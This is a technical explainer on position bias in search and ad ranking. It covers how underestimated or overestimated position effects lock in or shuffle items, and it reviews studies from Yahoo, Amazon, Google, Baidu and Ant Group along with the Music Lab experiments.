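The model shows that no order can last for similar items when *m* is above 1, and it gives the exact long-run shares. But because it leaves out chance in the clicks, the order changes in a completely regular pattern. A system that uses only the latest round alternates A, B, A, B. A system that averages all rounds also follows a fixed pattern. With *q* = 0.3, each round with A on top reduces A's lead in total corrected clicks per search by 0.033, and each round with B on top increases it by 0.087, so each round with B on top is followed by two or three with A on top. The pattern repeats every 18 rounds, with A on top in 13 of them and B in 5.

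Chance in the clicks makes the changes irregular, and its influence depends on how much data each round contains. While A is on top, its lead changes as follows:

| Searches per round | Average fall in A's lead, in corrected clicks | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 33 | 23 |
| 100,000 | 3,333 | 227 |

If the system updates after every search, almost every change of order is due to chance, so "random shuffling" is accurate. With 100,000 searches per round, the items rotate fairly predictably. If the system uses only the latest round, 1,000 searches per round are enough to make the items swap nearly every time, since A keeps slot 1 by chance in only about one round in 14.

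Chance can also shuffle items when the position estimate is correct. If two items are equally relevant and *m* is 1, their averages stay close and they keep swapping places. These swaps don't reduce clicks, because both orders are equally good. An order that freezes or keeps changing can also have other causes, so how much engineers can learn about *m* from either pattern is a separate question.

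### The cost in clicks

With A on top, a page gets an average of 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.14 clicks. With B on top, it gets 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.13. The difference is always (1 − *p*) × (*r*A − *r*B), so the wrong order loses few clicks if *r*A and *r*B are close or if users look at both slots almost equally often.

| Outcome | Time with A on top | Expected clicks per page | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
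| Right order | 100% | 0.14 | None |
| Averaging with *q* = 0.3 | 72% | 0.137 | 2% |
| Strict alternation | 50% | 0.135 | 3.6% |
| Lock-in of the worse item | 0% | 0.13 | 7% |

The comparison overstates the clicks lost to lock-in because it leaves out the cases in which the better item gets locked in. Suppose a system with *q* = 0.8 handles thousands of similar pairs, averages its clicks and starts each pair from a tie. The worse item gets locked in for roughly a quarter of them, so the average over all pairs is about 0.137 clicks per page, the same as for the system with *q* = 0.3. If both systems use only the latest round and start each pair in a random order, both average 0.135.

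Overestimating the position effect causes a small loss for every pair of similar items. Underestimating it causes no loss for most pairs, but a minority lose 7% for as long as the assumption stays in place. Underestimation can also keep an order in place after it has become wrong. For example, if A is on top and users' tastes change so that B becomes the better item, with relevances of 0.08 for A and 0.10 for B, A stays on top.

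The losses have an upper limit because neither failure occurs when one item is sufficiently more relevant than the other. With *q* = 0.8, the worst case for lock-in is a lower item just under 1.6 times as relevant as the top one. If the top item's relevance is 0.08, the wrong order then loses about 14% of the clicks on the page. With *q* = 0.3, the worst case for strict alternation is a better item just under 1.67 times as relevant as the other, which loses about 8% of the clicks.

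### Adding bids

In an ad auction, the engine ranks by bid times estimated relevance, so the top ad keeps its place only if

its bid × its relevance > *m* × the lower ad's bid × the lower ad's relevance

Lahaie and McAfee describe estimates of this kind at Yahoo in *A Bayesian Approach to Efficient Ranking in Sponsored Search*. Each estimate is an ad's clicks divided by the number of searches times a position effect. Yahoo set the position effects in advance for 60 kinds of position, defined by an ad's rank, its part of the page and the layout of its competitors. Yahoo occasionally revised the values during June 2010, but they varied by only 2% on average over the month. These nearly constant values resemble the model's fixed *q*, but their stability is not evidence that they were wrong.

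Suppose that B bids $1.00 per click and that the engine uses only the latest round. The bid A needs depends on whether A is trying to take slot 1 or already has it:

| Assumed *q* | A takes slot 1 with a bid above | A keeps slot 1 with a bid above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (underestimated effect) | $1.28 | $0.50 |
| 0.5 (correct) | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| 0.3 (overestimated effect) | $0.48 | $1.33 |

If the position effect is underestimated, A's owner can escape lock-in by bidding 60% more than should be necessary. After the next update, the owner could cut the bid to just over $0.50 and still keep the slot. Any bid between $0.50 and $1.28 leaves whichever ad is on top in place. If the effect is overestimated, any bid between $0.48 and $1.33 makes the ads alternate.

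A wrong estimate also changes prices. An advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its place, so A would pay $0.50 per click in slot 1 instead of $0.80 if the engine assumed 0.8. The engine would then lose revenue even though the right ad is on top. A small overestimate raises both the price and the revenue. If the engine assumed 0.45, A would keep the slot but pay about $0.89.

The engine could also weaken these effects by giving its click-rate estimates less weight, raising them to a power γ between 0 and 1 before multiplying by the bid. Lahaie and David Pennock introduced this change in earlier work and showed that it can raise revenue. Lahaie and McAfee argue that it can also make rankings more efficient when the estimates are uncertain. The estimates are noisy because clicks are rare and new ads keep arriving. In Yahoo's data, the best γ averaged 0.64 for search terms with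 few clicks and 0.78 for those with many.

The same power applies to the error, so *m* becomes *m* to the power γ. If two ads are equally relevant and the engine assumes 0.8 when the true value is 0.5, the owner of the lower ad normally has to bid 1.6 times as much as its rival to move up. With γ = 0.64, it has to bid only 1.35 times as much. At γ = 0 the engine ranks by bid alone, so clicks no longer affect the order. Lowering γ also reduces the effect of real differences in relevance.

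### Longer lists and new items

On a longer page, each position *k* has its own error, *m*ₖ = *e*ₖ ÷ *ê*ₖ, the true examination probability divided by the assumed one. An order lasts only if *m*ₖ times the relevance of the item in position *k* falls with every position down the page. For two neighbouring items, the ratio of their positions' errors takes the place of *m* from the two-slot model.

Suppose attention halves with each position, from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2, but the system's estimate drops by only a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6 to 0.45. Neighbouring items can then stay in either order indefinitely if neither is more than 1.5 times as relevant as the other. With relevances of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08, all six orders persist. With ten items and the same error at every step, all 3,628,800 orders persist if the best item is less than 1.5 times as relevant as the worst. The final order then depends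 much more on the starting order than on relevance. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) describes this kind of feedback for a whole product assortment, where position bias makes item popularity more unequal.

If the system instead estimates that attention drops by two thirds at each step, it overestimates the position effect. Three items with relevances of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08, ranked in that order, get relevance estimates of 0.10, 0.135 and 0.18. The system then reverses the list, leaving only the middle item in place, and the next round's estimates restore the original order.

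The error can be much larger at the bottom of the page than near the top. In the earlier clipping example, an ad in a position few users look at was estimated at only a fifth of its true relevance, so it would have to be more than five times as relevant as the top ad to displace it.

The same errors affect new items, and the outcome depends largely on where the system first shows them. Suppose that B, with a relevance of 0.08, holds slot 1, the system assumes *q* = 0.8, and newcomers start in slot 2. If newcomers with relevances of 0.09, 0.10 and 0.12 arrived one after another, none would move up, because a newcomer needs a relevance above 0.128 to displace B. If the system instead gave newcomers a first round in slot 1, one with a relevance of only 0.06 could stay there, because B would drop to slot 2 and get an estimate of 0.05. Lock-in therefore protects whichever item is on top, old or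 new. A long record of earlier clicks would protect B from such a newcomer only if the system still used those clicks.

With *q* = 0.3, weak newcomers get too much exposure. A newcomer with a relevance of 0.05 would get an estimate of 0.083 from slot 2 and displace B. In that round, the page would average 0.09 clicks instead of 0.105. B would return in the next round with an estimate of 0.133, and the two would keep alternating even though B is 1.6 times as relevant.

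## How an underestimated position effect locks in the top item

Overestimating how often users look at low positions is enough to lock in the top item. Engineers rarely do this deliberately. The error usually enters unnoticed through the training data or the training method.

### Raw clicks as labels

The simplest way to underestimate the position effect is to ignore it. A system that ranks by plain clicks treats every position as equally visible, which means *q* = 1 in the two-item model. Analytis and colleagues list several sites that sort by raw popularity or used to, including Google Scholar, which once ordered articles by citations, and Goodreads, which orders readers' comments by likes.

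Training a click model on unadjusted clicks has much the same effect. *Nudging neural click prediction models to pay attention to position*, a 2023 paper by researchers at Amazon, shows this in a simulation with 1,000 items and five positions. An item of average appeal gets a click 27% of the time in first place but only 0.7% of the time in fifth. A first model ranked the items, and the simulation showed the top fifth of its ranking in first place, the next fifth in second place, and so on. A second model was trained on those clicks without position data, so it attributed all the extra clicks near the top to the items themselves. Among equally good items, it gave higher scores to the ones the first model had placed higher, which carried over the first model's misjudgements.

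Adding position as an input to the same simple logistic regression model solved the problem in this simulation, but in real systems engineers can record every position, give it to the model and still correct too little for its effect.

### Past click rates as features

Ad systems often feed an ad's click history back into the click model. *Modeling and Simultaneously Removing Bias via Adversarial Neural Networks* (Moore, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2018) describes such inputs for search ads at Microsoft, including how often an ad was clicked when shown for a given query. These histories help predict clicks, but they also partly reflect the positions in which the ad appeared.

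Including past click-through rates in the model can cancel a correction for position. Suppose the model receives each shoe shop ad's past rate (8% for A and 4.8% for B) as well as its position. As long as the ads keep their places, the past rates alone predict the next batch of clicks, so the model can fit the data without learning a position effect. When the engine then enters first place for both ads, the predictions don't change and A stays first.

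Moore and colleagues point out that a model can hardly promote an ad for a query if the engine has rarely or never shown the two together. They simulated the loop with a pool of 100,000 ads, of which about 10% would get a click if shown. In each round, the current model picked the best two ads from each of 250 random sets of 10,000, and the next model trained only on the ads picked in the last two rounds. After 100 rounds, the click rate in the training data was 43%. Position had no influence on clicks in this simulation, so selection alone raised the rate above the pool's 10%.

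Their remedy trains parts of a neural network against each other. One part condenses the features of the ad and the query into a short summary for predicting clicks. A second part, the adversary, is trained to predict from that summary how prominent the ad's position was, and training penalises the summary when the prediction is accurate. A separate branch handles position and adds its contribution at the end. For ads it has not shown before, the engine sets the position in that branch to first place.

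Moore and colleagues report more accurate estimates on synthetic and real search-ad data. They also describe a trade-off between removing the bias and predicting clicks well. Good ads usually appear near the top of the page, so a summary that leaves out position may also lose some information about an ad's quality.

### Neural models that ignore position

A large neural model can neglect position even without click histories. *Nudging neural click prediction models to pay attention to position* attributes this to position having only a few possible values, while some other features in ad logs, such as the ad's identity, have a great many. The model can fit its training data well from these more detailed features and make little use of position. In the simulation with 1,000 items, a neural network that received the positions still scored equally good items partly by their earlier positions.

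The Amazon researchers looked for the same fault in two public logs, which covered search ads from Tencent's Soso engine and display ads from the advertising company Criteo. They trained three neural models and compared predicted with actual clicks at each position. The predictions matched the actual clicks on the training data. On later data from Soso, the models predicted too many clicks at every position, with the largest excess in the least prominent ones.

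A general fall in click rates could explain an excess at every position, but not why it was larger lower down. It was probably larger there because some ads had moved down the page and the models did not lower their predictions enough. The problem did not show up when the researchers split the log at random instead of by date, because ads and positions were then paired in the same way in both parts. An engineer who tested the models on a random sample of old clicks would therefore have missed the problem.

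The fix changes where training starts. A small model first learns to predict clicks from position alone, and the main model then learns only a correction to it:

P(click) = σ(*f*(item, position) + *g*(position))

Here *g* is the position-only model, which stays fixed while *f* is trained. Like the averages in the clicks-over-expected-clicks method, *g* exaggerates the position effect at first, and *f* has to reduce it. On the shoe shops' log, A and B would again come out equal, although B should be ahead.

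The researchers then made the bias worse on purpose. They took the 1,000 Soso ads with the highest click-through rates in the later data and deleted their first-place showings from the training data. The table gives predicted clicks as a share of actual clicks for these ads, so 1 would be correct. (The measure groups predictions into bands so that the many rarely clicked ads do not dominate.)

| Neural model | No correction | Separate position tower | Position-first training |
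|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| DeepFM | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| MaskNet | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

At face value, the uncorrected MaskNet would rank one of these ads above a fairly judged rival only if the ad were at least 1.36 times as relevant. The fix lowers this threshold to 1.28 for MaskNet and from 1.17 to 1.04 for the plain network.

The true shortfalls are probably smaller than the measured ones. The researchers chose ads that did well in the test data, and some of those ads were lucky, so even a perfect model would have predicted fewer clicks than they got. This doesn't affect the comparison between columns, because they cover the same ads. The fix reduced the error for all three models, but by less than half for two of them.

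The change barely affected ordinary accuracy scores. For MaskNet, the chance of scoring a clicked showing above an unclicked one rose from 71.4% to 71.5%. All these tests used stored logs, so none of the models chose the ads that users saw next. The tests show that models underestimate the position effect in practice, but not that an item then stays on top.

### Popularity gaps without lock-in

Lock-in is different from a widening popularity gap, so checking whether clicks become more concentrated on a few items does not reliably detect it. In the earlier two-item example (relevances of 0.10 for A and 0.08 for B), A gets 71% of the clicks when the order is right. If the worse item, B, is locked into slot 1 instead, it gets only 62%. Clicks are split more evenly in the locked-in order, so a measure of inequality would be lower with lock-in than without it.

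Popularity can also become more unequal without any difference in quality. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach ran a long simulation of this kind in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (2026). They started from four real data sets of films, music and shop products. In each of 50 steps, a recommender gave every user a list of 30 items, the user picked one at random and rated it, and the recommender retrained on the enlarged data. They tested eight personalised algorithms and a baseline that recommends the most popular items.

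Recommended items became popular much faster than they would have under random recommendation. On the Epinions data, 8,485 users each added one rating per step to a catalogue of 8,462 items, so random recommendation would have added about one rating per item per step, and recommended items gained markedly more. Nearly all the algorithms eventually concentrated ratings on fewer items, with exceptions such as a neural model that spread ratings more evenly on the smallest film data set. Some of the most accurate algorithms also recommended a shrinking share of the catalogue.

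Holzleitner and colleagues assumed no position effect within the list, but the cut-off after 30 items acts as an extreme one, because the user never sees item 31. Weighting clicks can't correct for that, since an item outside the list gets no clicks. The simulated users chose at random, so no item on a list was better than another. The simulation therefore shows how exposure concentrates, but it can't show whether a worse item displaced a better one.

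xQuAD and Calibration, two methods that reorder the lists in favour of less popular items, reduced the concentration throughout the 50 steps on the larger film data set. The effect was clear only at strong settings, and on the sparser Epinions data it was sometimes small.

A top item can also stay on top because users' tastes change. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) model a user whose interest in an item changes in response to seeing it. They prove that repeated exposure pushes interest towards one extreme or the other if, on average, each showing increases strong interest and deepens strong dislike by more than some minimum amount.

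In their simulation, each system showed the user five items at a time. Each click or missed click slightly changed the user's interest in that item, by an amount that differed between items. The user considered the five items independently, so position had no effect. Over 5,000 steps, four of the five systems quickly narrowed their recommendations to the few items whose appeal grew most with exposure, while the fifth, which chose items at random, did not.

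The systems with the best information about the user narrowed fastest. One was given the user's exact current interests, another was given how strongly each item would reinforce interest, and both narrowed faster than two systems that had to learn from clicks. Better estimates, including a perfect correction for position, would therefore not prevent this kind of persistence. Jiang and colleagues find that a system can avoid it by limiting how often it shows any one item, which requires a steady supply of new items.

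In the two-item model, a better item stays ranked below a worse one while tastes remain the same, whereas in Jiang and colleagues' model, the user comes to want the items on top. A click log could look much the same in both cases, with a few items keeping their places and collecting most of the clicks.

### The Music Lab experiments

A good test of lock-in needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the ranking, and several runs with the same items to see whether a different early history leads to a different final order. A single run isn't enough, because a wrong order can look stable. Analytis and colleagues prove that once an order stops changing, each item's click rate settles at a fixed value. If B holds slot 1 in the two-item model without any correction, the rates settle at 8% for B and 5% for A, so B appears to be the better item in the log.

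The theorem assumes a fixed set of items whose quality never changes, and it does not give the time the order takes to settle. On a site where new items arrive every day, the order might never settle.

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes Music Lab, the best-known test with repeated runs. On the study's website, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors could not see other people's choices, and their downloads were used to measure quality. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with all download counts at zero.

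The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid whose order had nothing to do with downloads. In the second, each world listed its most downloaded songs first. Download counts made success more unequal and less predictable in both versions, especially in the second. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could finish almost anywhere. The song "Lockdown" by the band 52metro ranked 26th in quality, but came first in one world and 40th in another.

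The second version corresponds to a ranker that sorts by raw clicks. The difference between the versions suggests that sorting adds to the effect of visible counts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of position, because the layout also changed from a grid to a list and sorting the songs by downloads makes the counts easier to notice. A visitor might have chosen the top song because it came first or because many others had downloaded it.

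In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested whether song rankings recover from a wrong order. They let downloads accumulate among their 12,207 participants and then reversed the counts in some worlds, so the most popular song swapped counts with the least popular, the second with the second from last, and so on. Another world kept its true counts for comparison.

For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs recovered in the long run, so the reversed order did not fully last. But popularity matched quality less closely than it would have without the reversal, and visitors downloaded fewer songs in total. In the 2006 results, the weakest songs had no such push and rarely succeeded.

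This pattern fits the stability condition, under which a lower item moves up if it is sufficiently better than the one above it. The best songs could overcome a bad position, but middling songs had little advantage over their neighbours.

The experiment probably overstates how long a bad position alone would hold an item back. A good song also started with a false low count, and it had to make up that difference before it could rise. Some songs still low at the end might have recovered with more visitors. The visible counts also discouraged people from trying these songs. Most ad rankers don't show users how many clicks each ad has received, so they lack this source of lock-in.

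### Pictures that climbed from the bottom

Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019) report apparent counter-evidence in *The Few-get-richer*. They paid 786 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, $0.15 each to choose one of 20 pictures of cats and dogs and rate it. The choices appeared as buttons in a vertical list with the cats first, and participants could see only three or four without scrolling.

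In four groups, the order stayed fixed. In four matching groups, the system reordered the list by clicks as people chose. Every picture began with a count of one. The groups had about 100 participants each and differed in how many of the 20 pictures were dogs:

| Dog pictures | Cat pictures | Clicks on dogs, fixed order | Clicks on dogs, ordered by clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 3 | 44% | 53% |
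| 12 | 8 | 37% | 69% |
| 8 | 12 | 40% | 76% |
| 3 | 17 | 27% | 71% |

Dog pictures started at the bottom in every group, but ordering by clicks raised their share each time. Three dog pictures attracted a larger share than 17 did. This happened because 55% of participants described themselves as dog people, and when there were only three dog pictures, their clicks went to the same few buttons, which soon moved up. In their higher positions, the pictures also attracted people with no strong preference. Germano and colleagues attribute the slight drop from 76% to 71% to chance, because the group with eight dog pictures happened to include more dog people.

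The result shows that an item that starts on top need not stay there, but lock-in among similar items is still possible. Germano and colleagues estimated that moving up one place made a picture 1.22 times as likely to be chosen. This advantage is mild between neighbours but compounds to a factor of about 44 between the bottom and the top of the list.

The difference in appeal was much larger than the advantage of being one place higher. Roughly calculated from the paper's estimates, each of the three dog pictures was about 11 times as attractive as each of the 17 cat pictures, apart from any effect of position. The cats' lead was also weak, because every picture started with the same count and a single click could lift a dog picture above all the cats that had none. In the reversed Music Lab worlds, by contrast, the best songs started with lower counts and had to catch up.

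Each group also produced only one history. The hundred or so choices in a reordered group depended on one another, so they do not show how often the same pictures would have ended up in a different order. No group started with the dogs on top, either. The experiment is good evidence that ordering by clicks can magnify a preference, but it was not designed to detect lock-in.

Germano and colleagues' own theory allows lock-in. They prove that if one class has clearly fewer items than the other and most users are indifferent between the classes, the smaller class always ends up on top. If the classes are nearly equal in size, several final orders may be possible. Within a class, all items in their model are equally attractive, and the higher one gets more clicks. Early luck can therefore decide which dog picture comes first, and ordering by clicks can then keep it there.

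## How an overestimated position effect arises and unsettles rankings

A good ranker can lead the model that replaces it to overestimate the position effect. A good ranker puts relevant items at the top of the page, so the top places get extra clicks both because more users look there and because the items there are better. A model trained on those clicks may attribute all the extra clicks to position.

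### How better ranking distorts the estimate

The shoe shops' ads show this on a small scale. B has a relevance of 0.12 and A has 0.10, and users look at second place half as often as at first. Suppose the model has no feature that distinguishes the two ads. It then has to treat them as equally relevant and explain every difference in clicks by position:

| Order in the log | Click-through rate, first place | Click-through rate, second place | Estimated attention to second place, relative to first | Position effect |
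|---|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | 8% | 4.8% | 60% | Underestimated |
| Each order half the time | 8.8% | 4.4% | 50% | Correct |
| B above A | 9.6% | 4% | 42% | Overestimated |

When the engine corrects its order and puts the better ad on top, the model goes from underestimating the position effect to overestimating it. In the last row, the error *m* (the true figure for second place divided by the estimated one) is 1.2, and B is also 1.2 times as relevant as A. The two numbers must match because, when a system estimates the position effect directly from average click rates, *m* equals the average relevance of the items in the higher place divided by that of the items in the lower place. The better the ranker sorts items, the larger the overestimate.

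A model that can tell the ads apart may instead underestimate the position effect, because it can attribute the extra clicks to the ad on top. In the last row, first place gets 2.4 times as many clicks as second. If the dual learning algorithm started from equal scores, with a separate score for each ad, it would split that factor evenly between the position and the ad, and estimate that first place gets 1.55 times the attention of second, when the true figure is 2. The neural models that the Amazon researchers tested also tended to underestimate the effect. Overestimation is more likely if the model can't easily tell items apart, or if something in its training makes position the easier explanation.

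### The causal argument of Luo and colleagues

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking*, describe the problem with a causal diagram. The features of a query and a result influence the result's relevance, and so its clicks. They also influence the old ranker's score, and so the result's position. This makes the features a *confounder*, a common cause of position and clicks. As a result, results in first place differ from those in tenth place in quality as well as position, and a simple comparison of their clicks mixes the effects of the two.

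If *x* stands for the features of a query and a result, Luo and colleagues write the quantity that existing methods estimate as

P(user looks | position) = Σ P(user looks | *x*, position) × P(*x* | position)

where the sum runs over all possible features. A strong ranker fills first place with relevant results, so P(*x* | position) gives those results most of the weight there. Luo and colleagues replace it with P(*x*), the share of such results in the data as a whole. Every position is then judged on the same mix of results, as if someone had placed them without regard to relevance. This replacement is known as a *backdoor adjustment*.

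The derivation has a gap. The two versions of the sum differ only if the chance that a user looks depends on *x* as well as position. In the diagram it depends on position alone, so both versions give the same answer. The error must come from somewhere else, as the shoe ads show. The log records clicks but not whether users looked, so any method has to account for relevance before it can estimate examination, and its relevance estimates may be wrong. The causal diagram identifies a real source of confusion, but it doesn't prove that every method overestimates the position effect.

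Luo and colleagues call the error "propensity overestimation" and find it mainly at the top of the page. They express each position's examination probability as a multiple of the tenth position's. If the figure for first place is too high on that scale, the assumed gap between top and bottom is too wide, so this is an overestimated position effect. (If all ten probabilities were too high by the same factor, the order would not change.)

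### A simulation in which each ranker replaces the last

Luo and colleagues tested the argument in a simulation with a feedback loop. Their main data set comes from Yahoo and has 29,921 queries, with human judges' relevance labels for about 710,000 results. The simulation showed ten results per search and generated clicks from the position-based model, using examination probabilities based on eye tracking. Training ran for 10,000 steps of 256 queries each. After every 2,500 steps, the newest ranker took over ordering the results shown to the simulated users.

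They scored the final rankings by *nDCG@10* (normalized discounted cumulative gain). This metric adds up the relevance of the first ten results, giving less weight to lower results, and divides the sum by the sum for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. The table also gives results for Istella-S, a data set from an Italian search engine.

| Training method | Source of the position effect | nDCG@10, Yahoo | nDCG@10, Istella-S |
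|---|---|---|---|
| Raw clicks | None | 0.723 | 0.683 |
| Dual learning algorithm | Learned together with relevance | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| Luo and colleagues' method | Learned together, then adjusted | 0.768 | 0.718 |
| Randomized measurement | Experiment with shuffled results | 0.767 | 0.720 |

In this simulation on the Yahoo data, the dual learning algorithm's correction was clearly better than none, closing about three fifths of the gap between raw clicks and randomized measurement. But the algorithm overestimated the relative attention to first place, and the error persisted as one ranker replaced another. It came within 0.017 of randomized measurement, compared with 0.005 in a separate test with a fixed, weak ranker, which supports the claim that strong rankers make the problem worse.

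The adjusted method starts from the dual learning algorithm's estimates and works in three steps:

1. A neural network learns to predict the old ranker's scores from the features of queries and results.
2. With that part of the network frozen, a position part learns what it must add to reproduce the dual learning algorithm's examination estimates.
3. For each position, the method averages the network's output over all results in the batch, including those that stood elsewhere on the page.

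The third step is the backdoor adjustment, and the averages are used as the examination probabilities in inverse propensity weighting. The method's tiny lead over randomized measurement on Yahoo is best treated as a tie, because Luo and colleagues attribute it to the high variance of the randomized approach.

Freezing the network in the second step mattered. When Luo and colleagues trained a similar model on raw clicks without the separate steps, it soon underestimated the position effect instead. From about training step 3,000, it estimated that users looked at first place far less than at ninth, and the rankings stopped improving. The same clicks can therefore lead to an overestimate or an extreme underestimate, depending on how the training attributes them to position and relevance.

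The simulated users followed the position-based model exactly, which real users do not. The scores also measure how good the rankings were, not how often they changed, so a ranker that kept swapping equally relevant results would score the same as one that left them in place.

### Does the old ranker bias a two-tower model?

*Towards Disentangling Relevance and Bias in Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Google, similarly argues that the position tower in a two-tower model can absorb part of an item's relevance, because the previous production model used relevance to choose the positions. *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models* (De Haan and Hager, 2024) describes this as a shortcut. In a production log, position is already a good guide to relevance, so the model can predict many clicks without learning much about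 the content. But the engine discards the position tower when it ranks, and so loses whatever that tower learned about relevance.

Zhang and colleagues report theoretical and experimental evidence of harm to the relevance tower and propose three remedies. One is dropout, which randomly switches off the position tower's output during training so that the relevance tower can't depend on it. All three remedies improved results on public data and a large industrial data set.

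In their 2025 paper on two-tower models, Hager and colleagues object that confounding can't be the full explanation. A two-tower model receives both the position and the features that influenced it, so it already accounts for the common cause. They trace the problem to models that can't reproduce how users click. Their argument starts from the point at which training stops improving the model. There, the prediction errors must cancel out in two ways:

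- for each item: Σ (share of showings) × (true click probability − predicted probability) = 0, summed over positions
- for each position: the same sum, taken over items

The logging policy determines the shares because it sets how often each item appears in each position. The first lemma covers a model that can match the true click probabilities everywhere. Its errors can all be zero, so they cancel whatever the shares are. As long as the data allow only one such solution, logging with a strong ranker leads to the same position estimates as logging with a random one.

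The second lemma covers a misspecified model. Some of its errors can't be zero, so training can only balance positive errors against negative ones. The shares determine how much each error counts, so a different ranker leads to different estimates. The distortion is worst when the errors are related to where the ranker puts items.

The model that couldn't distinguish A from B fits this description. If it used the true position effect and gave both ads their average relevance, it would predict too few clicks for B and too many for A. When each ad spends half its time in each position, these errors cancel within each position and the estimated position effect stays correct. When B is always on top, the first position has only underpredictions and the second only overpredictions. Training removes these errors by widening the estimated gap between the positions beyond its true size.

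Hager and colleagues checked both lemmas on query data from Bing, with a million simulated searches in each training run. They used the strongest ranker they could train and varied the share of searches with fully random order. When the model matched the simulated users, it recovered the true position effect whatever that share was. The exception was a version with a separate score for every item, which needed at least some random searches.

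They then introduced three mismatches:

| Mismatch | Set-up |
|---|---|
| Wrong form | The relevance tower was linear, but the users' preferences were not |
| Missing features | The old ranker used 136 features, and the new model received only 100 of them |
| Expert labels | The old ranker sorted by human judges' labels, which the features can't fully predict |

In each case, the position estimates were slightly wrong even with completely random rankings, and the error grew as the rankings became less random. A ranker that put the *least* relevant results first distorted the estimates just as strongly. The distortion therefore comes from the relationship between the old ranker's placements and something the new model doesn't capture, not from the old ranker's quality in itself.

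With the reweighting for uneven placement described earlier, the estimates were the same for any share of random searches above zero, and the only error left was the small one caused by the mismatch.

The third mismatch matters to the dispute because Zhang and colleagues had simulated strong rankers by sorting results by expert labels. In an extended abstract of the 2025 paper, Hager and colleagues attribute the earlier experiments' troubling results to this choice. When they replaced the expert labels in their own version with a neural network trained on those labels, the old ranker had much less influence. This criticism of the simulations is convincing, but it doesn't explain why the remedies also helped on Google's industrial data. The second mismatch is a plausible reason, since production rankers often rely on business rules or signals that a later model doesn't receive.

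De Haan and Hager looked for the effect in real clicks from the Chinese search engine Baidu. They first trained a model to imitate Baidu's ranker, whose scores are not in the data. Judged by expert labels, the imitation reached an nDCG@10 of 0.353, compared with 0.317 for a random order, so Baidu's ranker did tend to place relevant results higher. They then trained several models on the clicks:

| Model | nDCG@10 |
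|---|---|
| No position tower | 0.366 |
| Two-tower model | 0.375 |
| Two-tower model with dropout | 0.369 |
| Two-tower model with the backdoor adjustment | 0.366 |

If the position tower had been absorbing relevance, the two remedies should have helped, but neither did. De Haan and Hager conclude that this data set shows no evidence of confounding. The test is weak, though, because placement may have had too little connection with relevance to cause much distortion. The imitation of Baidu's ranker was only slightly better than random by the experts' standard, while a model trained on expert labels reached 0.539. The scores also don't show whether the estimated position effect was correct, because ranking quality can fall for other reasons.

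### Blending an overestimate with an underestimate

In *Mitigate Position Bias with Coupled Ranking Bias on CTR Prediction* (2024), Zhao, Liu and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, compared estimated position effects with data from randomized traffic in a live app that recommends nearby shops. They call a recommender's tendency to put items with higher click rates at the top *ranking bias*. It is "coupled" with the position effect because both raise the click rates of the top positions.

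For 1% of the traffic, the app showed shops in random order. On those pages, shop quality didn't depend on position, so the differences in average click rate between positions gave the true position effect. Zhao and colleagues divided the highest average click rate for any position by the lowest, both in the predictions of a model that took position as an input and in the random traffic. The model's ratio was 1.39 to 1.47 times the true one. In the notation of the two-item model, *m* was about 1.4 between the best and worst positions.

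They attribute the overestimate to *regularization*, a penalty on large weights that keeps a model from fitting noise. Their example has ten item features and one position feature, each with a true weight of 1 (−1 for position). A relevant item stands on top and an irrelevant one below it. With a penalty of 0.001 times the sum of the squared weights, they compare the true weights with weights that exaggerate the position effect:

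| Weights | Prediction error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: items 1, position −1 | 0 | 0.0110 | 0.0110 |
| Exaggerated: items 0.9, position −1.1 | 0.0004 | 0.0093 | 0.0097 |

One larger weight for position adds less to the penalty than ten larger weights for the items. Training minimizes the total of this penalty and the prediction error, so it selects the exaggerated weights even though they predict less accurately.

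The mechanism is sound, but it probably explains only part of the error in the app. Making the penalty 100 times as strong raised the overestimation ratio only from 1.39 to 1.47. Most of the overestimate was already present with the weakest penalty tested, so other causes, such as features missing from the model, may have contributed more.

The Amazon researchers' models made the opposite error because they could fit the log more easily with detailed item features than with position. In both cases, either item features or position could explain the logged data, and the model's design favours one of them.

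Their remedy combines two models with opposite errors. One takes position as an input and overestimates its effect. The other doesn't receive the position at all, so it predicts the same clicks for an item everywhere and underestimates the effect as far as possible. The blended prediction is

*w* × (prediction with position) + (1 − *w*) × (prediction without position)

Changing an item's position changes only the first part, so the blend shrinks the estimated position effect to *w* times its original size. If some random traffic is available, a formula gives the weight that brings the blend's average predictions closest to the observed click rates:

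*w* = Σ (*g*ₖ − *u*ₖ)(*a*ₖ − *u*ₖ) ÷ Σ (*a*ₖ − *u*ₖ)²

Here *g*ₖ is the average click rate at position *k* in the random traffic, and *a*ₖ and *u*ₖ are the average predictions of the models with and without position, respectively. Suppose the click rates in the random traffic are 6% in first place and 3% in second. The model with position predicts 6.5% and 2.5%, and the model without it predicts 4.5% for both. The formula gives *w* = 0.75, so the blended predictions are 6% and 3%, which match the observed rates.

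Running two models doubles the computation, so Zhao and colleagues use an approximation. They train one model with position as an input, but replace the true position with a random one in a share 1 − *w* of the training examples. This weakens the connection between position and clicks, so the model learns a smaller position effect.

The blend corrects the position effect on average but not necessarily for each item. One model underrates an item that has always been shown at the top, the other overrates it, and a single weight won't cancel those two errors for every item.

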